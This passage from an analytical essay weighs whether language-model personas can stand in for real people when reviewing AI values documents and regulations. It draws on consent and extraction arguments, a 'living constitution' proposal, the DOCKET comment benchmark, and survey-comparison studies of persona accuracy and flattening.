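The argument about losers may not apply to values documents, since Lazar and Manuali say that equality and authorisation matter much more for the state's coercive power than for a chatbot's conversational norms. They see little harm in using language models to help the public design chatbots. That seems right for a clause about tone, but it is less clear for a clause about whose wishes an assistant follows when a family disagrees about treatment, especially if the hospital chose the assistant and the patient can't switch to another.

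### Taking without asking

*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) adds the objection that simulations can be extractive, meaning that they take value from a community's experience without return, consent or meaningful participation. Language models probably learned what carers complain about partly from carers' own posts on public forums. A developer can now generate those complaints for a few cents, and the carers get neither money nor a say in the document.

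A developer could reply that a conscientious writer might read carers' memoirs before drafting the patient clause. The writer would also be using the carers' experience without asking, and most people would call it research. The difference is that memoirists publish in order to be read, and the writer wouldn't claim afterwards to have consulted them. So the charge of extraction is weak against a developer that uses personas to prepare for a consultation. It is much stronger if the personas replace a consultation that would have paid the carers and listened to them.

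Luo and colleagues don't want to ban simulations. They are concerned with models of whole populations that inform public policy, and they set three preconditions:

- Nobody should treat a simulation of a marginalised group as a neutral technical finding. It should play no significant role in a decision unless the modellers have checked it against what the community reports about itself, produced the calibration data together with the community, and disclosed what variation the model can't capture. If they can't do this, they should leave the group out of the simulation and say so prominently.
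- Nobody should simulate a population without its participation. Affected people should help choose the scenarios, outcomes and assumptions before anyone builds the model, and then help validate it. Before the results inform a recommendation, they should receive them in plain language and have a formal chance to dispute the interpretation.
- Nobody should simulate without accountability. The official record should name who commissioned the simulation, who selected the scenarios and who validated it. Whoever commissions it should not control the validation, and affected people need a formal way to challenge how others use it.

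The first precondition responds to the danger that a simulation can become the baseline for later decisions once it is in the record, even if everyone agrees that it is provisional. This could also happen in a company's files, where a note that "simulated families accepted version B" might lose the word "simulated" by the third revision.

One requirement is probably too strict. Luo and colleagues count any divergence between the model and a community's own reports as a failure of the model, but members of a community often disagree, so a model can't match all of them. The bigger difficulty is cost. To meet all three preconditions, a developer would have to bring affected people together, agree on the questions with them and hear about their experience, which is most of a real consultation. The simulation would save money only if the developer could reuse it, for example to check later edits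 to clauses that the same people had already discussed.

Luo and colleagues also warn that accurate simulations can be dangerous. A government could use a model of how immigrants respond to policy to design better services for them, but a hostile government could use the same model to plan deportations. Similarly, a developer reviewing a values document could use a model that predicted objections well to learn which groups would complain in public and which would put up with a bad clause.

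### If the simulation were perfect

Suppose a model could predict every objection that each affected person would raise to a draft, in that person's own words, and how a discussion would change that person's mind. No such model exists, but imagining one helps separate the arguments about accuracy from the other arguments for people taking part themselves.

The practical obstacles that Agnew and colleagues describe would disappear, and so would the worry that personas sound like outsiders. Most of the argument from understanding would also fail, because the developer could ask the model what the daughter meant and get the answer she would have given. Defenders of participation should admit that a developer that only wanted to find the faults in its wording would have no reason left to prefer a real panel.

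The consent argument would hold even if a model predicted people's answers perfectly. Dworkin's painting example already assumes a perfect prediction, because he stipulates that the owner would have taken the $100. The argument from authority would hold too, since nobody would have appointed the model or given it the power to make concessions. But a developer could avoid both arguments by never claiming that anyone had agreed to the document.

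A perfect simulation couldn't avoid the argument from power so easily. The simulated daughter might say, correctly, that she would go to the newspapers if the company ignored her. The company could then ignore her and prepare its press statement, and no newspaper would hear from her. A real objection carries weight partly because the person might act on it. With a perfect simulation, the company would know in advance how the real daughter would react, while she might not know that it was considering the clause.

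The problem of extraction would get worse as the model improved. The real daughter might choose not to tell a technology company that she sometimes resents her father, but a perfect model of her would reveal it. If she didn't know about the prediction, she couldn't refuse it the way she could refuse an interview.

The argument about changing one's mind would still partly apply. The developer would learn what the daughter would have thought after an afternoon with the eldest son. The document might be just as good, but the two of them would keep their old opinions and be no closer to understanding each other.

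### People who cannot attend or whom nobody heeds

The view that affected people must take part themselves is weakest when they can't. Parents already ask chatbots about their babies' fevers, and a document about AI values written today may shape systems used by people not yet born. If only participants count, babies and future people get no say, which is worse than having an imperfect substitute.

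Dworkin makes an exception that covers some of these cases. A doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding may ask whether the man would consent to a transfusion if he could. If the answer is yes, the man loses nothing by not being asked, because he was already disposed to consent. The same reasoning could apply to an adult patient who can no longer make decisions but whose views are known. It doesn't apply to a baby or a future person, who has no earlier views to consult, so somebody else has to judge what would be good for them.

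The arguments about authority and power suggest that whoever speaks for people who cannot take part should be an identifiable human whom others can question and replace. A simulated child, or a simulated citizen of 2080, might still give that person ideas. Allowing such representatives amends the view that affected people must take part themselves. Those who can take part must be able to, and accountable humans speak for the rest.

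The amendment needs a limit, because a company could otherwise declare anyone it finds inconvenient to be unreachable. Unlike a baby, the daughter could take part if somebody paid for the night nurse, and a developer should have to try that before it simulates her.

Taking part in a real consultation, however, may achieve nothing. Oleart and Palomo Hernández observed a European Citizens' Panel on virtual worlds, also in 2023. The organisers planned one session in a virtual environment but held nearly all of it by ordinary video call, with little interaction between participants. The organisers' staff pooled the groups' proposals and put together the final set for a vote. The two researchers judged the resulting recommendations very friendly to business. Citizens can sincerely reach pro-business conclusions, and both researchers are critical of such panels in general, but their description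 shows how much organisers can influence what a panel appears to have said.

They say that institutions sometimes use panels for "participatory-washing", which means staging a consultation to persuade the public that a decision was democratic. A participant in such a panel may have less effect on a document than a simulated critic whose objection the writers take seriously. So if the developer consults the daughter, it also needs some obligation to respond to what she says.

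### A constitution that records disagreement

The most developed alternative to simulated review comes from Denmark. Beltoft and colleagues proposed a "living constitution" for a national AI model, which citizens and developers would keep revising together. They want such a document to have five properties:

- iterative, with a public procedure for moving from one version to the next
- modular, so that people can revise one section without rewriting the others
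- justifiable, with a source or reason for every statement
- positional, so that readers can see who wrote it and for whom
- legitimate, because representatives of all affected people helped to make it

After deliberation, a committee marks each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. It marks a provision as settled when nobody has a serious objection left. An underdetermined provision deliberately leaves a question open until someone uses the model, for instance because laws differ between countries.

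A contested provision contains a main text and at least one minority text. Each minority text has the same standing as the main text and comes with a record of who proposed it and why. The committee may mark a provision as contested only if the disagreement continues after informed discussion, is shared by a group and not just individuals, and concerns values rather than facts. The same committee must write all the texts, because a separate body might draft the minority text badly.

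In the patient clause, for example, the main text might have the assistant support the patient's own choice, while a minority text, proposed by families who decide together, might have it help the patient hand the decision to relatives. Beltoft and colleagues compare this to judges' dissenting opinions, which later courts sometimes adopt. In their proposal, the document keeps the conflict visible, and the people who train and deploy the model decide how it handles a contested clause. The model could describe both positions, follow the main text unless a particular service chooses the other, or refer the case to a human.

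The rule that a disagreement must belong to a group has a drawback. If the daughter were the only person to notice that the clause ignores carers, she couldn't have it marked as contested. She could still propose a new provision, but the committee could reject it.

Under the proposal from Beltoft and colleagues, any citizen could propose provisions or claim that one is contested. They admit that such input alone ranks as tokenism on Arnstein's scale of citizen power, which runs from staged participation up to real control. They therefore want the committee to have delegated authority and to include developers and citizens chosen by lot.

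The researchers used a simulation to test whether hostile citizens could wreck the process. The simulated citizens acted according to fixed probabilities, without a language model. There were 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of them developers. In each of 100 rounds, citizens made 20 proposals and the committee voted. A run passed if at least 90% of the provisions in the final document were harmless. The largest share of hostile citizens at which at least 95% of runs still passed was 55% when the hostile citizens proposed harmful provisions and 80% when they flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement.

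These figures depend heavily on the assumption that every developer on the committee means well. Beltoft and colleagues also varied the developers' share of the seats, with at least three-quarters of citizens hostile and the two attacks mixed:

| Developers' share of seats | Median share of provisions that were harmless |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 75% | 100% |

This result follows from the assumption about who has bad intentions, so it doesn't show that developers should be left in charge. If the developers had bad intentions, giving them more seats would make the document worse. The researchers acknowledge that a large developer majority reduces citizens' power, and giving citizens power was the reason for having the process.

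The committee also fell behind when nobody was hostile. It could handle 20 items per round, and new proposals alone filled that limit, so every claim of disagreement added to the queue. Only 77% of harmless proposals were added to the document. A real committee would need more capacity or stricter limits on what it considers.

Beltoft and colleagues also criticise Claude's constitution. The 2023 version borrowed from outside documents, including the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, while the current one relies on Anthropic's own arguments and is harder to divide into parts. They call the result illegitimate. That is harsh, since the public didn't choose Apple's terms of service either, and readers can at least dispute a stated argument. But the arguments don't show whether anyone outside Anthropic agrees with them. A record of who proposed and opposed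 each clause would show this.

Nobody has yet tried the living constitution with real citizens or trained a model on it. The proposal also has no real protection against a committee that ignores what citizens tell it, and Beltoft and colleagues can only urge developers to take the contributions seriously. Simulated critics could still help with early drafts by suggesting provisions for citizens to consider. They couldn't supply a minority text, because its record has to include the real group that put it forward.

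## Do simulated critics raise the objections real people raise?

A developer who relies on personas to suggest objections needs to know how many of those objections real people would also raise, and how many real objections the personas would miss. The closest evidence comes from US federal regulations. An agency proposing a rule generally has to publish the proposal, invite anyone to comment, and respond to the significant comments.

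These comments can change the text. Spangher and colleagues cite a proposal that required airlines to tell disabled passengers when staff had loaded their wheelchairs. One commenter wanted airlines to tell passengers when their wheelchairs were not on board instead. The final rule requires airlines to tell passengers that their wheelchairs have been loaded before the cabin door closes, and to tell them if a wheelchair did not fit. A good simulated critic would have raised the commenter's objection while the agency was still writing the proposal.

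For DOCKET, Spangher and colleagues collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. They tested whether language models could come up with the points real commenters had made.

### Precision and recall

Suppose real patients, relatives and nurses raise ten different objections to the patient clause. A simulated panel raises twenty, and five of these make the same point as a real objection. Two of the five raise the same objection, about the work that falls on the daughter, so the five cover only four of the ten real objections.

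Precision = 5 / 20 = 25%

Recall = 4 / 10 = 40%

Precision is the share of the simulated critics' objections that some real person also raised. Recall is the share of real people's objections that the simulated critics also raised. A developer can usually increase recall by asking the critics for more objections. Suppose real people raised ten objections, and the developer asks the critics for 60 instead of 20. If 15 of the 60 match six of the real ones, recall rises to 60% and precision stays at 25%, but the writers have three times as much to read.

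Both figures depend on how strictly a judge compares the objections. "The clause ignores carers" and "The clause should warn relatives how much nursing they would have to do" are about the same subject, but only the second asks for a warning, so only a lenient judge would count them as a match.

### How the DOCKET test works

The test covers 558 dockets, each the file on one rulemaking. Commenters often make several points in one letter, so the researchers had a model split the letters into separate claims, 43,371 in all. They also merged near-identical letters, so the about 98,000 copies of the same text that one campaign sent the Department of the Interior would count as a single letter. The test can therefore show whether models raise the points that people made, but not whether they can estimate how many people made them.

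It works like this:

1. A model reads the provisions of a proposed rule and lists the claims it expects the public to make, each tied to a provision.
2. In the version with personas, the model writes seven lists, one each as a company or trade association, a labour union, an advocacy group, an expert organisation, a state or local government agency, a law firm and an ordinary individual. The researchers pool the lists.
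3. Software finds up to three real claims from the same docket that are closest in meaning to each of the model's claims.
4. GPT-4o-mini labels each pair as same, related, different or opposing. Only "same" counts as a match.

The personas are short. The union persona, for example, mentions worker safety, job protection and fair labour standards, and includes an instruction to cite experience on the job. Whether such personas reproduce their groups' typical opinions is a separate question.

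A person who checked 52 of the pairs without seeing GPT-4o-mini's labels agreed with 86.5% of them. In a wider check of eleven steps in the process, an annotator accepted 97 of the 102 labels that could be judged right or wrong, but could see the labels before judging them. So the large differences in the results are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

The matching method also limits how well a model can do on a busy docket. GPT-5-mini wrote 47 claims per docket on average. With three comparisons per claim, it could match at most 141 real claims, and the busiest docket had 12,857. But half of the dockets had 48 or fewer real claims, and the published scores are averages that count every docket equally.

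### How many claims matched

| Model | Precision, no personas | Precision, personas | Recall, no personas | Recall, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.5% | 21.0% | 27.0% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.6% | 19.8% | 40.4% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 20.3% | 37.8% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3% | 32.5% | 33.3% | 45.6% |

A fifth model, Llama 3.1 8B, had a precision of 22.1% and a recall of 35.1% without personas.

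Personas greatly increased recall and hardly changed precision. Most of the gain came from the larger number of claims. GPT-5 wrote about 52 claims per docket without personas and 166 with them, and a longer list will match more of the objections real people raised. A developer might get much of the same benefit by asking a model without a persona for three times as many objections.

Llama 3.3 70B is an exception. With personas it wrote only about half as many claims, yet its recall still rose by 12 points. Perhaps seven short lists contain less repetition than one long list. This is only one model, but the result suggests that personas can increase the variety of claims as well as their number.

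Asking models for fewer claims barely affected precision, which varied by less than 0.4 points across requests for 5 to 50 claims. The models apparently couldn't rank their claims by how likely real people were to make them, so a developer who asks for the five most important objections shouldn't expect to get the five that people would raise.

Facts improved GPT-5's precision more than personas did. When the researchers gave the model studies, statutes and other evidence taken from comments on other rules, precision rose from 18.1% to 24.7%. Spangher and colleagues take this as a sign that models lack information about what each group cares about, which a persona doesn't supply. They may be right, but recall fell from 37.8% to 28.6%, so the facts seem to have made the model's claims narrower as well as more realistic.

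### What the models left out

The researchers sorted GPT-5-mini's claims and the real ones by what the commenter wanted and what kind of argument the commenter used. These are some of the results, for the model without personas:

| Type of claim | GPT-5-mini | Real commenters |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a change to the proposal | 85.9% | 43.8% |
| Opposes the proposal outright | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Supports the proposal | 2.2% | 12.2% |
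| Argues about procedure | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| Argues from values such as fairness | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| Argues from experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

If a simulated panel treated the patient clause the same way, it would comment at length on how the assistant should establish that a patient is "able to decide". It would seldom object that an AI system should not take sides in a family, though some real families surely would. A developer who saw only the panel's comments might conclude that the clause needed better definitions, even though some people wanted the company to delete it.

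The prompt may explain part of this gap. The model was told to make concrete points about particular provisions and to mention specific requirements and thresholds, which makes procedural suggestions more likely. It was also asked to forecast public comments, whereas a simulated critic would be asked for objections. A developer could tell some critics to argue that the clause should not exist. But Spangher and colleagues found that the procedural tone and preference for modest changes persisted when they used personas.

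Models also failed to show which provisions were controversial. They made claims about 78–99% of the provisions in a docket, while real commenters addressed 46% and concentrated on a few of those. GPT-5-mini wrote roughly the same number of claims whether real commenters had made three or thousands. If a simulated panel raises as many objections to one clause of a values document as to another, the developer can't infer that people care equally about both.

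None of this is obvious from the output, because the models were much better at sounding like commenters than at making the points that commenters make. When the researchers compared complete letters, 65–82% of the models' lines of argument and features of style matched those of real commenters. In a letter about renewable fuel, GPT-5-mini, writing as an individual, invented a declining local biodiesel plant and the people affected, writing "I saw friends and cousins pick up second jobs or leave town". Arguments from experience are useful to a developer mainly as evidence that something has happened to somebody, so inventing more of them would fill the gap in the table without providing that evidence.

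### Whose side the models took

Sometimes a model and a real commenter addressed the same point but took opposite sides. Spangher and colleagues measured how often the model sided with each group:

Agreement = same / (same + opposing)

GPT-4o-mini without personas agreed with government commenters 68% of the time and with labour unions 38%. The researchers ran each of the five models with and without personas, and in eight of these ten runs the model agreed with unions less than with any other group. The gap was smaller for GPT-5, which agreed with unions 61% of the time without personas and 56% with personas.

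These figures are less reliable than those for precision and recall, because they depend on the label "opposing". When four other models reviewed a sample of GPT-4o-mini's labels, they confirmed only 18–33% of the pairs it had labelled "opposing" and mostly labelled the rest "related". But agreement with unions was also unusually low when two other models relabelled all the pairs, so the pattern is probably real.

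This doesn't show that the models are prejudiced against unions. Three quarters of union claims are about safety, compared with 6% of the models' claims, and Spangher and colleagues estimate that this difference in subject explains about half of the gap. Other commenters may disagree with unions too. Real claims from different dockets at the same agency agreed with union claims 14% of the time and with other groups' claims 23–36% of the time. A fair comparison would use people and models commenting on the same proposals, but the researchers had only six suitable pairs involving unions.

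Their best guess is that the models side with the typical commenter. That would be less troubling than a bias against workers, but it would still be a flaw in a critic, because a developer consults a panel partly to hear from people with atypical positions.

Telling a model to write as a particular group, such as a union, did little to make its claims resemble that group's real claims. Personas matched their own group's claims 1.04 to 1.15 times as often as chance would predict, and other groups' claims 1.03 to 1.07 times as often. The persona did have a large effect on which side a model took. GPT-5 agreed with unions 76% of the time when it wrote as a government agency and 51% when it wrote as an individual.

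This is the most worrying result for using group personas as critics. A model playing the eldest son might oppose the patient clause, as many real sons would, but give the same reasons it would give in any other role.

### When a missing match matters

An objection that matches no real comment may be vague or mistaken. It may also be a good point that nobody thought of, or one that people would have made if they had known about the proposal. In DOCKET, between 55% and 63% of the models' claims were on the same topic as a real claim but made a point no commenter had made. Another 8–17% resembled no real claim. The researchers didn't ask anyone to judge whether these claims were good.

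When the goal is to surface arguments, a precision of 20% mostly means more reading, since the writers can discard the bad objections. Many real objections also match nobody else's. Half of the provisions that drew any comment in DOCKET drew no more than two, so it is normal for only one person to make a point.

Low precision is a much bigger problem when estimating opinion. Four out of five claims from GPT-5's personas matched nothing a real commenter had said, so a developer who tallied those claims would mostly be counting opinions that no commenter had expressed.

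Low recall is bad for both purposes, because writers can't weigh an objection they never hear, and an estimate of opinion will wrongly put support for that objection at zero. Even with seven personas, GPT-5 missed about 40% of the real claims in an average docket. That recall is good enough to improve a first draft before real people see it, but not good enough for a developer to skip consulting them.

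How much the missing 40% matters depends on which claims it includes. Recall weights every claim equally, so missing a complaint about a reporting deadline lowers a model's score as much as missing the point about wheelchairs that don't fit. DOCKET could support a better measure, because the researchers traced which comments had influenced the final rules. In their sample, agencies adopted a commenter's wording in 26% of cases where a provision was new in the final rule, and in 11% of cases where the agency had modified an existing provision. But their recall scores don't separate the claims that changed a rule from the rest.

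### How much of human opinion models cover

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured something close to recall, using viewpoints instead of objections. The title refers to the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as reasonable. The researchers recruited 1,208 people in the United States and gave each person three contested questions from a set of 60. Participants wrote down their own views, voted on other people's statements, and rated how well answers from eight models represented their views.

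The researchers grouped people by their votes, much as Polis does, and treated each group as a viewpoint. A model's answer covered a viewpoint if the people who held it gave the answer an average of at least 4 out of 5:

Coverage = viewpoints covered / all viewpoints found

On gun control, for example, they found six viewpoints. An answer that satisfied only the people who wanted stricter laws and those with a mixed position would cover two of the six, or 33%. Those two groups made up about 66% of participants, so a score weighted by popularity would be about twice as high. The unweighted score is better for a developer looking for missed objections because it counts a rare viewpoint as much as a common one.

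The average model covered 39% of viewpoints. This result has an advantage over DOCKET's because the people who held each view, rather than a model, decided whether an answer represented it. But each model gave a single answer to a question, and a panel that can produce dozens of objections should cover more. When a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight models covered it, the figure rose to 69%. This is another reason to use several companies' models on a panel, though nearly a third of viewpoints were still missing.

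Coverage also depends on what the prompt reveals about the user. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) split online comments into single claims and checked how many of those claims a model's answer included. Answers included fewer when the user revealed a belief. A developer should therefore avoid telling simulated critics who wrote the clause or what the company thinks of it.

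The comments came from about 1,200 discussions on Reddit, whose users are disproportionately male. The researchers agreed with a reviewer that their results apply to that platform. Mundada and colleagues also found that models were bad at ranking opinions by popularity, which is another reason not to treat the simulated critics' objections as a poll.

The views models miss tend to be unusual. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) compared model output with two equal samples of human writing. The tasks were to invent uses for everyday objects, name unrelated words and write Harry Potter fan fiction. They measured how much of the first human sample was close in meaning to something in the second, and how much was close to something a model had written. On average, the models matched 35–47% of the human responses, depending on the task, while the second human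 sample matched about 89%. The gap was widest for responses unlike most of the others.

DOCKET lacks a comparison like this. Its recall scores would be easier to interpret alongside the recall of an equally long list of claims from real commenters, which might also be well below 100%.

Yang and colleagues tested small open models on creative tasks, so their results are weak evidence of how the best models would review a policy. But raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, may be a simple way to find unusual objections. It increased coverage on the object task from 21% to 50%, while the share of responses within the normal human range fell only from 97% to 92%. Adding more models helped less and less, since the later ones mostly repeated what the earlier ones had covered.

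Developers may also be able to train models to cover more perspectives. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) rewarded small models for matching as many different reference perspectives as possible without repetition. A model with 3 billion parameters scored an average of 27 when it was only asked for several perspectives, and 47 after training. However, another model wrote the reference perspectives and people only reviewed them, so the training may have taught the small model to produce the perspectives a larger model would produce.

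Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that producing many different answers doesn't guarantee covering the positions people hold. They reviewed 70 works that had appeared by mid-October 2026. Only four met their criteria for measuring coverage of human viewpoints, and none of the four measured it for a particular country or social group. So there is very little evidence on whether a panel of simulated critics can cover the range of objections within a group such as Filipino nurses.

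Scores that depend on a model's judgement also need some caution. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a set of tests built from written arguments, found that leading models tend to overestimate how many distinct viewpoints a text contains. They also misread arguments that concede a point before disagreeing. The daughter might well write, "Of course it's Dad's decision, but somebody has to do the work", and a model checking for matches could record her as supporting the clause.

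### From regulations to values documents

Models might do better on a values document than on a regulation. Spangher and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that the legal language of a proposed rule makes a model write like the lawyers and officials who produce such texts, whatever persona it has. If they are right, a persona should make more difference when the model reviews a plainly worded clause about patients and relatives. But objections to a values document will often be arguments from values or experience, the kinds GPT-5-mini neglected most.

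The models' training data may also have included some of the claims they were supposed to predict, because many of the comments had been on public websites for years before the companies trained these models. The models would not have this advantage with a newly written clause, which nobody has commented on yet.

The real commenters were people who had heard about a proposal, had an opinion and found time to write, so they were not a representative sample of the people affected by the rules. Individuals sent about 7.7 million of the 8.3 million comments that the researchers could analyse, while labour unions sent about 5,500. A carer who is up three times a night is unlikely to comment on a federal regulation. If a simulated carer made a point missing from the docket, the test would count it as unmatched even if thousands of carers agreed with it.

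The newest model in the test, GPT-5, dates from 2025, and the researchers ran it with little time to reason. Today's models are much more capable and could score considerably higher. Without personas, GPT-5 found more of the real claims than the older GPT-4o-mini did, but a slightly smaller share of its own claims matched real ones.

Spangher and colleagues also used each persona only once per docket, and they caution that their study measures what models do with simple prompts, not the best they could do. A developer could first interview real carers, put their words into the prompt, and let the critic revise its objections over several turns. Testing whether this works for a values document would require collecting real people's objections to the same draft.

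## Do personas hold the opinions of the groups they speak for?

In the DOCKET test, a model writing as a labour union gave much the same reasons as it did in any other role. But a persona with generic reasons could still take its group's side. Researchers can check this against surveys, which show roughly what share of older Koreans or American Catholics hold a given view. If personas matched those shares, a developer could estimate how a group would receive a clause without asking its members. If they don't, the eldest son's objection to the patient clause may still be a good one, but the writers can't treat it as evidence of what eldest sons think.

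### The first comparisons with surveys

In an early study with encouraging results, Argyle and colleagues (2023) described real participants in the American National Election Studies to GPT-3 and had it answer political questions as each of them. The researchers call this use of personas "silicon sampling". The correlations among GPT-3's answers resembled those among the participants' own answers, according to Wang (2026) in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*.

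Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, got a less encouraging result from nine models, 1,498 survey questions and 60 groups of Americans. For each question, they scored how closely a model's spread of answers matched a group's:

Alignment = 1 − distance / (*N* − 1)

*N* is the number of answer options, and the distance is the average number of steps that answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution of answers into the other. Suppose there are four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everybody in a group picks the first. A model that always picks the second scores 1 − 1/3 = 0.67, and one that always picks the last scores 0.

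On most topics, the models' answers differed from the US public's about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers on climate change differ from each other. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group brought its answers only modestly closer to that group's. None of the models closely matched the opinions of some groups, including widowed people and those over 65. One model that OpenAI had trained on human feedback gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%.

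Both results can be true, because a simulated sample can correctly show which opinions go together and still be wrong about how many people hold them. However, all these models are now obsolete.

### Korean personas on current models

Jang and colleagues ran a much newer test with 640 Korean personas, four for every combination of sex, age band, education and region. Each persona had a demographic profile and a written life story. GPT-6-sol answered as each persona, choosing between two positions on each of eight policy questions from national surveys.

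Within each demographic group, the share of personas choosing a position differed from the share of real respondents by an average of 29 percentage points. For example, 56% of real respondents wanted the government to support families through tax benefits instead of cash, but only 11% of personas did. Almost all the personas preferred flexible working for parents to higher parental-leave pay, compared with 61% of real respondents.

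A developer might be content to know which groups would like a clause more than others, but the personas predicted this no better than chance. In 110 comparisons between groups, they matched the direction of the real difference 49 times and reversed it 51 times, with ten ties. Where the real difference was more than five points, they still reversed it more often than they matched it, 19 times to 14.

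Removing parts of the personas showed which parts helped:

| What the model knew about the person | Average gap from the survey, by question |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41 points |
| "You are a Korean citizen" | 39 points |
| Sex, age, education and region | 30 points |
| A full profile with a life story | 31 points |

Adding life stories changed the personas' answers. Without them, 76% of personas wanted to prioritise renewable-energy technology over recycling technology. With them, 12% did, compared with 51% of real people. The stories didn't describe real people, so they could add detail to a persona but no evidence about what Koreans think.

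The personas also resembled each other too much. Jang and colleagues asked them three of the original survey questions, each with eight or nine options. Two personas of the same sex, age, education and region picked the same pair of options 46 to 47% of the time, but two real people from the same group did so only 4 to 8% of the time.

Changing the model didn't solve the problem. The average gap was 23 to 31 points across the six models, and none of them got more than 51 of the 110 directions right. When GPT-6-sol played Americans, the gap was 33 points, and 97% of those personas took a position on abortion that 61% of real Americans take. The gap doesn't seem to come from forcing a choice between two positions, which could exaggerate majorities if a model that leans slightly one way chose that side every time. It was just as large when the researchers added randomness to the answers, and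 no smaller when the personas filled in the original questionnaire.

### When the model knows the national result

Models do better if they start from a real survey. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, gave Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 a question, a demographic group and the national result, and asked for the group's spread of answers. The two models got the direction right for 79 to 83% of the 382 group differences that were too large to be sampling noise, counting a prediction of no difference as half right. A smaller model that Imam trained on published European survey results got 84%. Imam's company sells a product based on the smaller model, so there is little reason to suspect that Claude's figures are too high.

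The difference in method probably explains much of the contrast with the Korean result. Imam's models estimated percentages for a whole group, while Jang and colleagues' personas voted one at a time. When nearly all the personas vote the same way, the groups can't differ much. In a separate test on a Korean poll about nuclear reactors, Jang and colleagues included the party each persona supported in its profile, and their models did usually identify which group was more in favour.

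But most of the accuracy in Imam's test came from the national figure. On recent opinion surveys, assuming that every group answers like its country put 7.2% of answers under the wrong option, and Imam's model cut this to 6.5%. A statistical formula that adjusted the national figure by each group's usual difference from it got the direction of the difference right 77% of the time, without a language model. For a newly written clause, a developer would first have to survey the public. A model could then estimate how older people's or graduates' answers would differ, which might save the cost of recruiting large samples of each group.

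### Misportrayal and flattening

Sounding like a member of a group is a separate problem from matching the group's percentages. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared written answers from 3,200 people in the United States with those of four models from 2023. The study covered 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. Some people answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would.

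The researchers predicted that personas would resemble the imitations because people seldom state their identity when they write online, so a model can't easily learn which text blind people wrote. When a page does mention "a blind person", the writer may well be sighted. A model told to speak as a blind person therefore draws partly on what sighted people say about blindness. When asked about immigration, GPT-4's answer included regret at "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

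This misportrayal affected some groups far more than others. The researchers asked what life in America is like for each group and compared the answers using six measures on each of the four models. Personas of White people were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to White people's own answers in 23 of these 24 comparisons, probably because White people rarely mention their own race, while outsiders imitating them do. The same was true for people with impaired vision in 18 comparisons and for non-binary people in 16. On political questions, the effect was weaker for White people but appeared in more than half the comparisons for women, Generation Z, non-binary people and people with impaired vision.

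This effect did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive or to rewrite one more positively. A person's identity made little difference to the answers on these narrower tasks. The patient clause is more like the questions about life and politics. People also use the phrase "eldest son" more often about someone else than about themselves, so a persona with that label may well produce an outsider's idea of an eldest son.

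Giving the model a name typical of a group, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man" helped somewhat. The names usually brought the personas of Black men and women closer to what members of those groups wrote, but helped much less for White personas. But a name can't show that someone is blind or cares for a parent.

The second fault is flattening, meaning that all four models gave less varied answers than the group's members did on nearly every measure. For example, personas of non-binary people often complained that others ignored their pronouns, while a real participant said he used two sets of pronouns and found the matter complicated. Across 100 answers to a question, the two GPT models tended to cover only three of five possible positions.

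Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson blame the way developers train models to predict text, which they say rewards the likeliest answer. This explanation is doubtful. Suppose 70% of a group would say yes to a question. The usual training method penalises a model according to the probability it gave to what people actually wrote:

Penalty = −0.7 × ln(*p*) − 0.3 × ln(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to "yes". The penalty is 0.61 when *p* is 0.7 and 1.39 when *p* is 0.99, so this training favours a model that reproduces the minority's answers.

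Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, explains the flattening more convincingly. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, contains what Kang calls a "mixture of voices", and further training to make it a helpful assistant suppresses that variety. The 99% approval rating for Biden fits this explanation, because it came from a model trained on human feedback. If Kang is right, developers could avoid much of the flattening by using base models, but misportrayal would remain because the training text still would not identify its authors.

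In Yang and colleagues' creative tasks, raising the temperature to make outputs more random helped small models find unusual responses, but GPT-4 began writing nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's. GPT-4 matched people only on a measure of unusual wording, on which nonsense easily scores high.

Newer models still have both faults. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), whose latest version uses Claude Opus 5.5, found that personas built from demographics varied only 70% as much as the real people. Their answers matched those Claude gave without a persona 75% of the time, but matched those of the person they were meant to represent only 61% of the time.

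Developers may not need group labels to find objections. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also measured the range of answers each kind of persona produced, including answers about the possible harms of an app for renting other people's personalities. Random personas with details such as a pet and a favourite meal usually produced the widest range, and every model could produce its widest range without personas that specified race, gender, age or disability. A developer who only wants more objections could therefore use descriptions like these and avoid attributing stereotyped views to blind people or Black women.

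### Cultural, political and moral outlooks

Many uses of simulated critics depend on the model knowing how cultures differ. Chuyao Wang tested this against the European Social Survey, using 42 questions in 30 countries and 685 respondents from each. When the personas included only gender, age and birth year, the simulated country averages had no correlation with the real ones (a median of −0.03 across questions). Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52. Adding details about education, politics, income and households did not consistently improve it further.

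The model was therefore using an assumption about the country that did not change with the facts about the person. Wang notes that the assumption could come from measured opinion or from what people say about a country. A match with the averages doesn't show which, and the two can differ. In earlier research, people largely agreed on a nation's character, but their view didn't match the measured personalities of its people.

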